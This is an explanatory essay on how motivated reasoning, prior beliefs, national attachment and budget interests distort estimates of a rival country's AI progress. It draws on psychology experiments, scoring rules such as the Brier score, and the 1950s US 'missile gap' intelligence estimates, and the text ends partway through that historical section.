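# Motivated reasoning in judgments about rival nations' AI progress, and how to correct it

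## What motivated reasoning is and how it can bend an estimate of a rival

Motivated reasoning is weighing evidence so as to reach a conclusion one wants, usually without noticing. Psychologists have studied it for decades, mostly in people judging their own health, their own abilities or their political party's policies. It also matters between rival countries, where officials, companies and citizens often have a stake in their estimates of the other side's strength. Many of these estimates are now about artificial intelligence (AI). People argue about the capability gap, which is the distance between two countries' best AI models, measured in months or test points. Governments use estimates of this gap when they decide what to spend, what to export and how cautious they can be.

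An estimate of a rival's AI progress can be too high or too low. Threat inflation is rating a rival's capability or intent higher than the evidence supports. National overconfidence is making the same error about one's own country's standing or capability, and it often goes with rating the rival too low. Motivated reasoning can produce either mistake, but so can several other causes, some more innocent and some less so, and most of the difficulty is in telling them apart.

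### How a wish gets into a judgment

The standard account of motivated reasoning comes from the psychologist Ziva Kunda. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) distinguishes an accuracy motive, which is the wish to get the right answer, from a directional motive, which is the wish to reach a particular answer. Both affect which memories, beliefs and rules of inference a person brings to a problem. People with an accuracy motive use those that seem most appropriate, while people with a directional motive use those most likely to lead to the conclusion they want. An analyst may have both motives, caring a great deal about being right while still hoping that the rival is behind.

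According to Kunda, however, people accept the conclusion they want only if they can build a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer. They don't notice that they built the case from only part of what they know, and that if they had wanted the opposite conclusion, they might have built a case for it just as easily.

Motivated reasoning can bend an estimate through selective search, among other routes, because people who ask themselves whether something is true tend to look for instances that fit. In an experiment by Snyder and Cantor (1979) that Kunda describes, participants read about a person and some days later judged whether that person suited a particular job. They recalled more extraverted behaviour when the job suited an extravert and more introverted behaviour when it suited an introvert, even though they had no stake in the answer. Kunda suggests that a motive may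 only set the question ("Are we ahead?"), and that ordinary habits of search then turn up evidence that fits.

The best-known way that motivated reasoning distorts judgment is through uneven scrutiny of evidence. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies, one finding that it deterred crime and one finding that it did not. Both camps found more fault with the methods of the unwelcome study, such as a small sample or missing controls, and they finished further apart than they began. Kunda's 1987 experiment came closer to isolating the motive. Participants read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, but only when the article described the danger as serious, and men showed no such split. Men presumably held much the same beliefs about caffeine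 beforehand, so the women's personal stake is a more likely cause than their prior beliefs. In a later study by Sherman and Kunda, readers with a reason to reject a finding could still tell its strong points from its weak ones, but they rated the strong points lower.

People can also choose a method of reasoning that suits the conclusion they want. Ginossar and Trope (1987) used a puzzle in which a witness to a hit-and-run says that the car was green, and participants know both how reliable the witness is and how common green cars are. People typically ignore how common the cars are. When the experimenters asked participants to answer as the lawyer for the green car company, they used that figure, and where green cars were rare, they gave a much lower probability that the car was green. The "lawyers" used the better statistical rule, which suggests that biased reasoning need not use a bad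 method. Kunda adds that the experiment could not rule out that playing a lawyer simply made people think harder.

Trying to be fair does not reliably help. In a follow-up by Lord and colleagues (1984), people told to be objective and unbiased still judged unwelcome studies more harshly. This bias disappeared when people were asked what they would have said about the same study if it had found the opposite. In experiments by Tetlock, people who expected to justify their judgments to others made fewer of some common errors, but only if they knew this before they saw the evidence.

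In *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) regard the basic effect as robust because researchers have replicated it across many topics and designs, but they find the evidence for the separate routes uneven. Selective memory is a small and inconsistent effect. Selective reading is common, even among clinical psychologists making diagnoses, yet people also seek out unwelcome material to rebut it. The evidence is clearest for uneven scrutiny of information people already have. The review leaves open what triggers motivated reasoning (whether a person's identity must be at stake, or money or convenience is enough), whether people confronted with bad news think differently or just think harder, and how to establish that a given biased judgment came from a motive. The last question causes the most trouble for judgments about rival nations.

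### Why a rival's AI progress invites it

According to Hutmacher and colleagues, motivated reasoning seems to be stronger when information is ambiguous and weaker when events can prove a belief wrong. For example, there is no point in believing oneself a great athlete if any attempt to show it will quickly prove otherwise. Estimates of a rival's AI are seldom tested this directly. Companies and governments keep training methods, computing resources and unreleased models secret, so an analyst has to fill in the gaps, and can do so in more than one way.

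An analyst can also compare two countries by many different measures, such as their scores on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks used to compare AI models), the price of running their models, chips, research papers or how widely people use the products. Each measure is defensible, but they can produce different results. An analyst who hopes to find a comfortable lead can settle on the measure that shows one without making an error that a colleague could point to.

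Finally, feedback is slow, and no one announces the true gap on a fixed date. A claim that the rival will catch up within two years takes two years to test, and by then the people who made it may be using another measure. All this is an extrapolation from experiments on caffeine, crime and cars, but the conditions are similar enough to make it reasonable.

Motivated reasoning can make an estimate of a rival too low or too high. Pride lowers the estimate, while fear raises it. Budget requests also raise it, because money to catch up or stay ahead is easier to get when the rival seems close. Someone who favours export controls on chips may want the rival to be far behind, as proof that the controls work, or close, as a reason to tighten them. A Chinese official seeking funds for domestic chips has a reason to rate China low, and an American executive seeking lighter regulation has a reason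 to rate it high. The direction of the bias therefore can't be inferred from a speaker's nationality alone. Experiments do link national identity to beliefs about other countries, but a speaker's job may matter as much as their nationality.

Two recent experiments, reported in Little and Nunnari's *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (2025), give that last thought some support. They rely on the fact that a rational reader should reach the same conclusion whatever order the information comes in. In the first, participants read reasons for and against real American ballot propositions, and some learned which party's politicians backed a proposition before reading, while others learned it afterwards. The order made no difference, which is evidence against partisan motives having biased their reading. In the second, participants were randomly assigned to argue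 for or against a proposition. Arguing in favour rather than against raised participants' stated support for the proposition by about 7% among people who learned their side after reading the material and by nearly 12% among people who knew it from the start. An official who reads intelligence on a rival while drafting a budget request is in much the same position as the people who knew their side from the start.

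### Two analysts who disagree honestly

Motivated reasoning is most easily confused with a difference in prior beliefs, meaning what people thought before they saw the evidence.

An analyst with long experience of a rival's laboratories might give an 80% probability to the claim that "the rival is within six months of us", while a sceptic with different but equally honest experience gives it 20%. Both then see a new test result and judge it three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, each should convert their probability into odds and multiply by three. The first analyst's odds rise from 4:1 to 12:1, or about 92%, and the sceptic's rise from 1:4 to 3:4, or about 43%.

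Neither of them is biased. They saw the same evidence, gave it the same weight and revised their estimates in the same direction, but one estimate is still above 50% and the other below.

A third analyst also starts at 20% but wants the rival to be behind. On any other question, this analyst would accept the same kind of test as three-to-one evidence. Here the result is unwelcome, so the analyst finds a reason to disregard it.

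| Analyst | Before | Weight given to the result | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 80% | 3 | 92% |
| Sceptic | 20% | 3 | 43% |
| Wishful | 20% | 1 (ignored) | 20% |

The harm grows with time. Suppose an equally strong result now points the other way. The two results cancel, so the sceptic returns to 20%. The wishful analyst counts only the welcome one and drops to about 8%. After three such pairs, the wishful analyst's estimate is below 1%.

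The third analyst is biased because of the uneven weighing, which an outsider who sees only the final numbers cannot observe. To that outsider, the sceptic at 43% and the wishful analyst at 20% both seem to doubt the claim, the second more strongly. Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, conclude that nobody can infer a motive from people's beliefs before or after they see the evidence. Groups' beliefs can diverge because they receive different information or trust different sources, even when every member is trying to get it right. American and Chinese analysts, who read different languages and different classified reports, fit that description well.

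### Why experiments struggle with the same problem

In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) argue that the two most common experimental designs often cannot show whether political motivation affected people's reasoning. In one, called outcome switching, participants read about a study whose methods stay the same but whose conclusion either suits or conflicts with their politics. In the other, called party cues, the information stays the same and the experimenter changes who endorses it. If people rate the agreeable version more highly, researchers tend to credit political motivation. This inference requires that the switch change the motive and nothing else that affects reasoning, but it usually changes other things too. For example, a conclusion that conflicts with people's politics generally also contradicts what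 they already believe about the facts.

An experiment might show some American analysts a report that a Chinese model has pulled ahead, show others a report that it has fallen behind, and find that the second group rates its report as better work. This result is open to the same misreading, because it could reflect either pride or sound inference. The earlier example shows how, with one more assumption. Suppose there is an even chance that the source of the test result is reliable and always right, and an even chance that it is worthless and right half the time. A report from such a source is exactly three-to-one evidence. After reading that the rival is within six months, the confident analyst should raise the chance that the source is reliable from 50% to 62%, and the sceptic should lower it from 50% to 29%. Both have followed Bayes' rule, and they now disagree about the quality of the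 source as well as about the rival.

A better test therefore compares how far people's beliefs move with how far they should have moved. In *Bayesian or biased?* (2020), the same three researchers asked 501 Americans how likely they thought each of 16 political statements was to be true, then showed them a signal, "true" or "false", that participants knew was right two times in three. Knowing the signal's accuracy makes it possible to calculate how far each person should revise each belief. Across two such studies, the researchers found little evidence for an influential theory that clever partisans are the most biased because they are best at explaining unwelcome facts away. People who did better on a test of analytic thinking ended closer to the correct answer. The researchers also point out that the heavy caffeine consumers in Kunda's experiment moved their beliefs substantially towards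 the research they complained about, which suggests that criticism of a report is a poor guide to whether the reader has absorbed it.

Many studies could not have distinguished motivated reasoning from the effects of prior beliefs, but this does not show that the bias is rare. *Reasoning about climate change* rightly argues that if the link between identity and judgment disappears once researchers account for prior beliefs, that link is not positive evidence of motivated reasoning, though it does not rule it out either. *The case for partisan motivated reasoning* (Williams, 2023) defends the view that party loyalty distorts belief. A 2024 experiment by Celniker and Ditto, which Hutmacher and colleagues single out, measured people's beliefs and wishes separately before they judged a study, and hid the study's result from some of them. Both beliefs and wishes contributed to the bias.

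A harder objection is that the honest sceptic's starting figure of 20% may itself be the product of years of selective reading. If so, the revised estimate will still be distorted, even if the sceptic weighs new evidence flawlessly. Whether to call such a person biased depends partly on what rationality requires, which no experiment can settle. In practice, the best one can do is ask where the starting figure came from.

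### Overconfidence, exaggeration and loyalty

Plain overconfidence is being surer than one's knowledge warrants. An overconfident analyst says 95% where 75% would be right and 5% where 25% would be right, and is as likely to do this when the news about the rival is good as when it is bad. A directional motive, by contrast, skews estimates in one direction.

Deliberate exaggeration differs from motivated reasoning in that the speaker knows the claim is wrong. An official who privately thinks the rival is two years behind but tells a legislature that it is six months behind has reasoned well and misled the legislature. The evidence for this is a discrepancy between public statements and private records, which historians can sometimes read but contemporaries rarely can.

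People also repeat what their side says without believing it. A survey respondent may say their country leads the world in AI the way a fan predicts a win for the home team. One check is to pay respondents for correct answers, which gives them a reason to say what they actually believe.

People can move from one of these categories to another. When Little and Nunnari assigned participants a side to argue for, arguing for it shifted how the participants said they would vote. An official who starts by exaggerating on purpose may come to believe the exaggeration.

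### Scoring an estimate

When analysts state their estimates as probabilities and the outcomes later become known, a reviewer can measure their error without guessing at their motives. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If an analyst is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance will happen. Measuring calibration takes at least dozens of forecasts, on questions that have a clear answer.

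Calibration alone is too easy to achieve. If half of a set of events occur, a person who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated and no use to anyone. The Brier score also rewards forecasters for telling the likely from the unlikely. It takes its name from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was trying to settle a long quarrel among meteorologists over how to grade forecasts. For yes-or-no questions the usual formula is:

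Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Scores run from 0, which is perfect, to 1, which is the worst possible, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. If the rival in the example was within six months, the confident analyst's 92% scores about 0.006 and the sceptic's 43% about 0.33. If it was not, they score about 0.85 and 0.18.

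A second convention adds up the squared errors for every possible answer, "no" as well as "yes". This doubles the score on a yes-or-no question, so the scale runs from 0 to 2 and constant answers of 50% earn 0.5. Forecasting studies use both conventions. A score of 0.3 is worse than constant answers of 50% on the first scale and clearly better on the second, so readers need to know which scale each study uses before comparing results.

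Squaring also removes the direction of the error. Suppose half of the Chinese advances on a list happen by their predicted dates. An analyst who gave each one a 70% chance and an analyst who gave each one 30% would both score 0.29. Subtracting the share of events that happened from the average forecast probability reveals the bias, which is plus 20 points for the first analyst, who overrated the rival, and minus 20 for the second, who underrated it.

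## Experiments on national attachment and beliefs about other countries

A score can show that an analyst overrates a rival, but to learn whether national loyalty caused the error, researchers have to compare how people who care about their country to different degrees interpret the same events. Herrmann (2017) did this in *How Attachments to the Nation Shape Beliefs About the World*, using a series of experiments within a national survey of Americans. The experiments focused on national attachment, meaning how strongly a person's sense of self is tied to their country.

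### Attachment, emotion and double standards

Studies of decision making often find that people's beliefs move further apart as they know more and have more at stake. Herrmann starts from this puzzle. If people disagree about world events mainly because they have different information, learning more should bring them together.

Herrmann argues that beliefs come partly from the observer's own emotions. People who are strongly attached to their country have more intense feelings, both positive and negative, about events abroad. These feelings affect how they interpret those events and which moral rules they apply. In the experiments, attachment to the United States was a primary driver of respondents' beliefs about globalisation, other countries and politics in the Middle East, and it led them to apply norms inconsistently. Herrmann concludes that people in effect rewrite reality to fit the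 course of action they already favour. On this account, a person who already wants a tough policy towards a rival comes to see the rival as dangerous partly because that view fits the policy.

Of these findings, the double standards are the strongest evidence of bias. As the previous section explained, two unbiased groups can draw opposite conclusions from the same report because they began with different beliefs about the facts. That defence works less well for a norm, because someone who thinks it wrong for a state to spy on foreign companies should think so whichever state does it. Different prior beliefs might justify a different guess about why the rival was spying, but not dropping the rule when one's own country breaks it.

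The claim about knowledge is the puzzle that Herrmann's theory is meant to explain, but it does not hold everywhere. In the experiments by Tappin and colleagues, people who did better on a test of analytic thinking ended closer to the correct answer. Both findings can be right, because analytic skill and knowledge of foreign affairs are different things. Well-informed people also have firmer starting beliefs and favourite sources, which could keep them disagreeing even if nobody had a motive to reach a particular conclusion.

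Another limit of the design is that Herrmann measured attachment rather than assigning it at random. An experimenter can randomize which country a news item describes, but not how attached a respondent is to the United States. Strongly attached Americans may also be more hawkish than weakly attached ones, or follow different news, and either could account for some of the apparent effect of attachment. Researchers can control for such traits only if the survey recorded them. They could remind a random half of the respondents of their nationality, but this would test the effect of a reminder, which is much weaker than a lifelong identity.

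The questions were also mostly about how countries behave and what they want. Feelings can more easily influence the answer to "Is this country acting aggressively?" than to "How many months behind the best American model is the best Chinese one?", because analysts can consult test scores for the second question, although they still have to choose among them. National attachment probably matters less for the technical question, but it is unlikely to have no effect, because many estimates of a rival's AI are forecasts. How far China will have come in two years depends on how much its government and companies decide to spend and what risks they accept, so forecasting it requires judging their intentions.

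### How prior dispositions colour a rival's signals

Governments send signals to correct each other's judgments about their intentions. A costly signal is an action that a state would be unwilling to take if it were insincere, such as letting inspectors into its nuclear plants. In theory, this makes the signal believable to anyone. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2020), in *The Price of Peace*, tested this on the American public in two survey experiments about the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme. The people who least needed reassurance were the most likely to revise their beliefs, so the signal widened differences of opinion.

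This is the opposite of what simple updating predicts. In the previous section's example, the sceptic moved almost twice as far in percentage points as the confident analyst, simply because the sceptic had more room to move. If everyone gave Iran's concessions equal weight, the most suspicious Americans should likewise have moved a long way. They may still be reasoning honestly, since a person who believes that Iran would sign a deal in order to cheat on it has no reason to find the signature reassuring. But a person can keep that belief despite almost any good news, which makes it hard to say what evidence could count against it.

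Experience does not seem to correct this bias. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, ran a signalling experiment on members of the Israeli parliament. Costly signals affected how resolved the legislators thought an opponent was, but how credible they found a signal depended on their general outlook on foreign policy rather than on their military or political experience.

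Committees do not seem to help either. *Diplomacy by Committee* (Wayne, Mukaigawara and colleagues, 2025) compared groups with individuals and found that groups rated an adversary's resolve higher at the outset and changed their minds less when new information arrived. Earlier, Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022) ran three large group experiments on several biases that tend to make people more hawkish, including the habit of marking down a proposal because the other side made it. Groups were as biased as individuals, and diverse groups did about as well as homogeneous ones. These results matter for intelligence services and ministries, which usually produce their estimates in groups, although resolve is again different from technical skill.

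Most of these experiments used ordinary citizens, and professionals might do better. Kertzer (2022), in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, pooled 162 comparisons in which political elites and members of the public received the same experimental treatment, and found that political scientists overstate how differently the two groups decide. This makes it less likely that professionals would do better, but doesn't rule it out, because politicians are not specialists in machine learning. A more serious limitation is that the experiments use short, invented scenarios. Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues (2023) found that telling participants a scenario was hypothetical made no substantive difference, but that adding contextual detail weakened the effects. An analyst who follows Chinese laboratories every day has far more detail than any survey respondent, so the size of an effect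 in a survey is probably a poor guide to its size in an intelligence agency.

The previous section suggested that pride lowers an estimate of a rival and fear raises it. *The Damocles Delusion* (Pomeroy, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that pride and fear always have opposite effects, because it found that people who feel their own country is powerful see more threat from abroad. Among Russian elites, a sense of Russian power predicted threat perception more consistently than competing explanations did. In an experiment in the United States, rising power increased threat perception compared with declining power. Pomeroy also analysed the text of American diplomatic records from the Cold War, which are useful because officials were speaking in private. In these records, a sense of American power was associated with a stronger sense of threat from the Soviet Union, China and the Viet Cong.

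If this is right, the same person can both overrate their own country and exaggerate the threat from a rival. An official may believe that American AI is far ahead and also that Chinese AI is an urgent danger. These beliefs are compatible, since a weaker rival can still do harm, but someone who reads only the official's warnings might wrongly infer that the official thinks the race is close.

### Taking the other side's perspective

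A common remedy for misjudging a rival is to imagine the rival's perspective. The usual argument for it rests on the security dilemma, in which each state arms itself for defence, fails to see that this frightens the other, and takes the other's response as proof of hostility. If states misjudge each other because they don't see how threatening they look, then imagining the rival's perspective should help.

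In *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024) report a survey experiment on perspective taking in China and the United States. Both publics showed the kind of thinking that the security dilemma describes, and Chinese respondents showed it more strongly. Taking the other side's perspective changed the policies people preferred, but often towards escalation rather than cooperation, depending on what they already believed about the adversary. This makes sense because someone who is convinced that a rival is hostile will imagine hostile thoughts when trying to take its perspective.

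Perspective-taking works better for treaties, at least for some people. Casler and Groves (2023), in *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes*, asked nearly 5,000 Americans whether the United States should ratify an invented but realistic agreement on climate change or nuclear proliferation. Before answering, some considered the view of the leader of China or India. Doing so raised support for agreements, but partisan attachments weakened the effect.

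Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, tried to reduce the sense of threat more directly, with parallel experiments in the United States and China in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They asked people to consider four things that scholars believe make the security dilemma milder: that one can sometimes tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, that the two economies depend on each other, that both sides have nuclear weapons, and that the dilemma affects both sides. None of these prompts easily reduced the sense of threat, including the last, which is close to what a well-meaning adviser would say to a hawkish official ("they are as afraid of us as we are of them").

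All three studies measured attitudes, such as support for a policy or a sense of threat. A less hawkish answer is not necessarily more accurate, and if the rival really is hostile, a more hawkish answer may be better. Researchers need a right answer to compare judgments with if they want to know whether perspective-taking improves them.

*Effort versus accuracy* (Landau-Wells, 2024) measured how accurately people can guess why others see an issue as dangerous. Half of a sample of 839 Americans explained why they saw either climate change or illegal immigration as dangerous by rating nine kinds of harm, from physical injury to financial loss. The other half guessed how people worried about that issue would answer. A guess counted as accurate if it fell within the range of answers that worried people had given, or near enough to be plausible. For comparison, Landau-Wells generated 500 sets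 of random answers to show how well a person could do with no effort.

On average, participants did better than chance, but only because of those who shared the belief that the issue was dangerous. Participants who saw little danger in it gave answers within the range less often than random answers did. Their wrong answers were still closer than random wrong answers, which suggests that they were trying but were mistaken. Sharing the worried people's sense of danger mattered more than sharing their party or ideology, and thinking about their emotions first did not significantly improve accuracy.

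Landau-Wells suggests that this could explain the mixed results elsewhere. People may be responding sensibly to a mistaken picture of their opponent. The participants in this study were Americans judging other Americans on familiar domestic issues, with no secrecy and nobody trying to deceive them. The task is presumably harder between the United States and China. By the same logic, an American official who regards export controls on chips as a modest precaution would struggle to guess why a Chinese official regards them as a threat, and therefore how much China might spend to escape them.

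*Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe, 2026), a monograph for the US Army War College, reviews this research and distinguishes perspective-taking from perspective-seeking. Perspective-taking means imagining the other side's view, which can backfire when people already feel threatened. Perspective-seeking means collecting information about that view and using it to test and revise one's assumptions. Abbe notes that few Americans speak a Chinese language and that travel between the two countries has become less frequent since 2020, so both sides have less information than they could. The monograph's recommendations include language training, education abroad and slower decisions. These are sensible inferences from the research, and perspective-seeking has the advantage of using information from outside the analyst's head. But the experiments above tested perspective-taking, so they can't show how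 much perspective-seeking would improve an estimate.

### Paying people to be right

The discussion so far has taken people's answers at face value, but some respondents may only be expressing support for their own side. Researchers have studied this problem most closely among American party supporters, who disagree even about facts such as whether inflation fell under a particular president.

Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, gave some people a financial incentive to answer factual questions about politics correctly. In their first experiment, each correct answer improved a respondent's chances of winning a gift card in a raffle. This reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers by about 55% compared with a control group that had no raffle. In a second experiment, paying for correct answers reduced the gap by about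 60%. When the researchers also paid a smaller sum to people who admitted they didn't know, the gap was about 80% smaller than in the control group.

Paying for "don't know" as well as for correct answers can stop cheering by respondents who don't know the answer, which paying for correct answers alone may not do. Suppose a question has three possible answers, a correct one earns $1, and the pleasure of giving the answer that flatters one's party is worth 10 cents. One respondent is 60% sure of the unwelcome answer and gives the party's answer a 20% chance. Honesty is worth 60 cents on average and cheering 30 cents (20 for the chance of being right, plus 10 for the pleasure), so this respondent answers honestly. Another respondent has no idea, so each answer is worth 33 cents on average. The pleasure of cheering raises the party's answer to 43 cents, so this respondent chooses it. If "don't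 know" pays 50 cents, the second respondent chooses that instead, and the first still answers honestly.

| Respondent | Unwelcome answer | Party's answer | "Don't know" | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% sure of the unwelcome answer | 60 cents | 30 cents | 50 cents | Unwelcome answer |
| No idea | 33 cents | 43 cents | 50 cents | "Don't know" |

Much of the apparent disagreement thus came from people who were guessing and whose guesses followed their party loyalty. Bullock and colleagues conclude that the gap in factual beliefs between the parties may be more illusory than real, and that Americans know little about politics but are often aware of it.

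Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot Be Serious*, found a similar result with questions about the economy. They paid some respondents for correct answers and showed others only an on-screen appeal to answer accurately. Both reduced the partisan gap. The appeal's success is surprising because, in the experiment by Lord and colleagues in the previous section, telling people to be objective did not stop them from judging unwelcome studies more harshly. An appeal can probably change what people report more easily than how they weigh evidence, since most people can stop favoring their party in their answers when asked but can't correct a bias they don't notice.

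Researchers disagree about what the shrinkage means. Bullock and colleagues emphasise that people say things they don't believe. Prior and colleagues also allow for the possibility that people could have worked out the less flattering answer but didn't bother until they had a reason to. In that case, the payment led people to form a belief rather than reveal one they already held. *Partisan Bias in Surveys* (2019), a review, adds that people make up some answers on the spot, so those answers are neither sincere beliefs nor cheering. Payment might also lead people to give whatever answer they expect the researchers to mark as correct. A Chinese respondent who thinks that an American laboratory is ahead, but expects the survey's answer key to follow the official line, would then have a financial incentive to hide that belief.

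The part of the gap that remains when people are paid is just as hard to interpret. It may be real disagreement, including disagreement caused by motivated reasoning, or it may be cheering by people who won't be disloyal for a small prize. Payment therefore only roughly separates sincere answers from insincere ones, and it can't show whether a sincere belief comes from bias or honest reasoning.

These experiments concern loyalty to a party, and how far they apply to loyalty to a country is an open question. The gap could shrink more for country, since an ordinary American has less practice defending a position on Chinese chips than on the president's economic record, and people give up guesses easily. It could also shrink less, if people find it more shameful to bet against their country than against their party. Similarly, when Chinese respondents overrate their own country's standing in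 surveys, their answers could reflect either what they believe or what they think a loyal citizen should say.

A more basic problem with paying people to estimate AI progress accurately is that someone has to know the right answer. This is easy to check for a question such as which country's companies built the ten highest-ranked models on a public leaderboard last month. Asking people such questions with and without payment would be a cheap way to find out how much of their public disagreement expresses loyalty rather than belief. But there may be no agreed answer for years about the size of the capability gap itself, and an official whose budget depends on the estimate has far more to gain from one conclusion than any prize for accuracy is likely to offer.

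## American estimates of Soviet missiles, 1957 to 1976

In the late 1950s the US Air Force was in much the same position as that official. It wanted money for bombers and missiles, and it also produced most of the American intelligence on how many the Soviet Union had. Analysts later worked out the true Soviet numbers, so we can measure how far off each estimate was. The estimates were much too high until 1961 and too low later in the 1960s. In 1976 a panel of outsiders argued that the estimates still understated the Soviet threat.

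### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which can carry a nuclear warhead between continents. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American politicians and journalists soon warned of a "missile gap", a Soviet lead in ICBMs that might allow a surprise attack on American bomber bases. The government made its own forecasts in secret National Intelligence Estimates. Officials under the director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) drafted them, and the intelligence branches of the State Department and the armed services could dissent in footnotes.

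American forecasts of Soviet ICBMs were fairly good before Sputnik. According to Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, analysts writing between 1954 and early 1957 expected the first ones to be ready for use in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. In December 1957 they forecast 100 ICBMs by mid-1959 and up to 500 by mid-1961, when the Soviet Union actually had four.

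*Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird) reprints a history by the journalist Fred Kaplan, who traces the figure of 500 to an earlier scare about bombers. Air Force analysts had reports of 28 Bison bombers over Moscow on one day in 1955. They assumed that the Soviet Union had built about twice as many, and used the factory's floor space to estimate how fast production could grow. They also assumed that Soviet leaders wanted to be able to destroy a long list of American targets, which would take about 500 bombers.

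Economists at the CIA then noticed that the bombers' tail numbers ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was evidently making bombers in batches of five, while the Air Force's calculation depended on batches of ten. Garthoff reports that the Soviet Union never had more than 150 heavy bombers, plus 50 fitted out as tankers, compared with forecasts of 700 to 800.

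This failure could have cast doubt on the assumption about Soviet aims, but Kaplan writes that the Air Force replaced the Soviet bombers in its estimates with the same number of missiles. Few of the CIA's sceptics questioned the assumption either.

By early 1960 the Soviet Union had tested fewer ICBMs than analysts expected, and the analysts lowered their forecasts. In the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (February 1960), the agencies forecast 140 to 200 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961. A committee then reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and could not confirm any outside the test range. In August the agencies could not agree on a new forecast and set out three. The table's mid-1963 figures come from the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, and its mid-1961 figures come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet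 Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The bottom row gives the numbers that CIA analysts later established.

| Agency | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 | Stake in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 200 | 700 | Wanted more bombers and missiles |
| CIA | 150 | 400 | Bought no missiles, but wanted a larger role in military intelligence |
| Army and Navy | 50 | 200 | Competed with the Air Force for money |
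| Actual launchers | 4 | 91 | |

### How much the budgets explain

Each service's forecasts matched its budget interests. A large Soviet force was the Air Force's best argument for a large force of its own, while a small one would leave more money for the Army's troops and the Navy's ships and submarines. Bird and Bird conclude that the worst exaggerations came from the service most likely to benefit from them. Both editors spent their careers at the CIA, which disputed these numbers with the Air Force, but the figures support their conclusion.

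The Air Force also interpreted ambiguous evidence in a way that suited it. Soviet ICBM testing paused for a long time in 1958 and 1959. Analysts at the CIA, the Army and the Navy thought the missile had problems, but Garthoff reports that the Air Force took the pause as a sign that the missile worked and that the Soviet Union was already deploying it.

The agencies' estimates also moved further apart after the review of launch sites. In February, according to an advance copy in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, the Army and Navy expected about 140 ICBMs on launchers in mid-1961 and the Air Force expected 185. In August, the Army and Navy expected 50 and the Air Force 200. The Air Force's increase was small and may have had other causes, but the review had found nothing to justify an increase. The two honest analysts in the first section's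 example, by contrast, changed their estimates in the same direction.

Kaplan describes intelligence officers at the Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, doing something like the selective search that Kunda described. One of them, George Keegan, had trained in a group whose job was to imagine what horrifying things the Russians might be doing and then find the evidence. Keegan later gave briefings on missiles hidden in barn silos and medieval monasteries.

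But budgets can't be the whole explanation. Intelligence officials at the State Department, which had no missiles to buy, forecast nearly as many as the Air Force. The CIA's forecast for mid-1961 was 146 launchers too high, about three quarters of the Air Force's error of 196. Its forecast for mid-1963 was 309 too high, about half of the Air Force's error of 609. The Air Force's budget thus seems to have mattered more for the more distant forecast, which had less evidence to constrain it. This comparison only roughly separates the effect of budgets from other causes of error, because the CIA had long relied on the Air Force's analysis of Soviet bombers and missiles and may have inherited some of its bias.

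The Army and Navy came closest to the truth, but this doesn't show that they were unbiased, because their interests favoured a low number and the true number was very low. National pride also happened to make their missile forecast more accurate. According to Kaplan, the head of naval intelligence had refused for years to believe that the Soviet Union had built an atomic bomb, because he had worked on the American one and doubted that anyone else could do it.

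Kaplan writes that few people in the CIA or the Air Force took the Army and Navy figures seriously, partly because the two services so plainly stood to gain from them. The budget motive was real, but officials who discounted the figures because of it were dismissing the best forecast they had.

It is harder to establish whether Air Force officers believed their own numbers. They used them in top-secret documents as well as in public speeches, which suggests sincerity, but some readers of those documents also decided budgets. Others certainly had reasons to exaggerate. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at the company that made the Atlas, an American ICBM, told Senator Stuart Symington in 1958 that the CIA was undercounting Soviet tests. A committee found no support for the claim and guessed that Lanphier's sources had also counted tests of shorter-range missiles.

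### What the analysts could not see

Most of the agencies' shared error came from ignorance. Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the estimates, described the problem in a February 1961 note that survives in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). American radar and other sensors could follow Soviet test flights, so analysts knew a good deal about the missile's range and likely accuracy, but the evidence on production and deployment was "fragmentary and equivocal". Kent would have preferred to give no numbers, but he thought the threat was too serious to leave them out.

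U-2 spy planes had photographed the test ranges but not most of the places where the Soviet Union might deploy missiles. The flights ended when Soviet forces shot down a U-2 in May 1960. In February 1959 Nikita Khrushchev falsely announced that the country had begun mass-producing ICBMs, and two CIA assessments that year accepted the claim.

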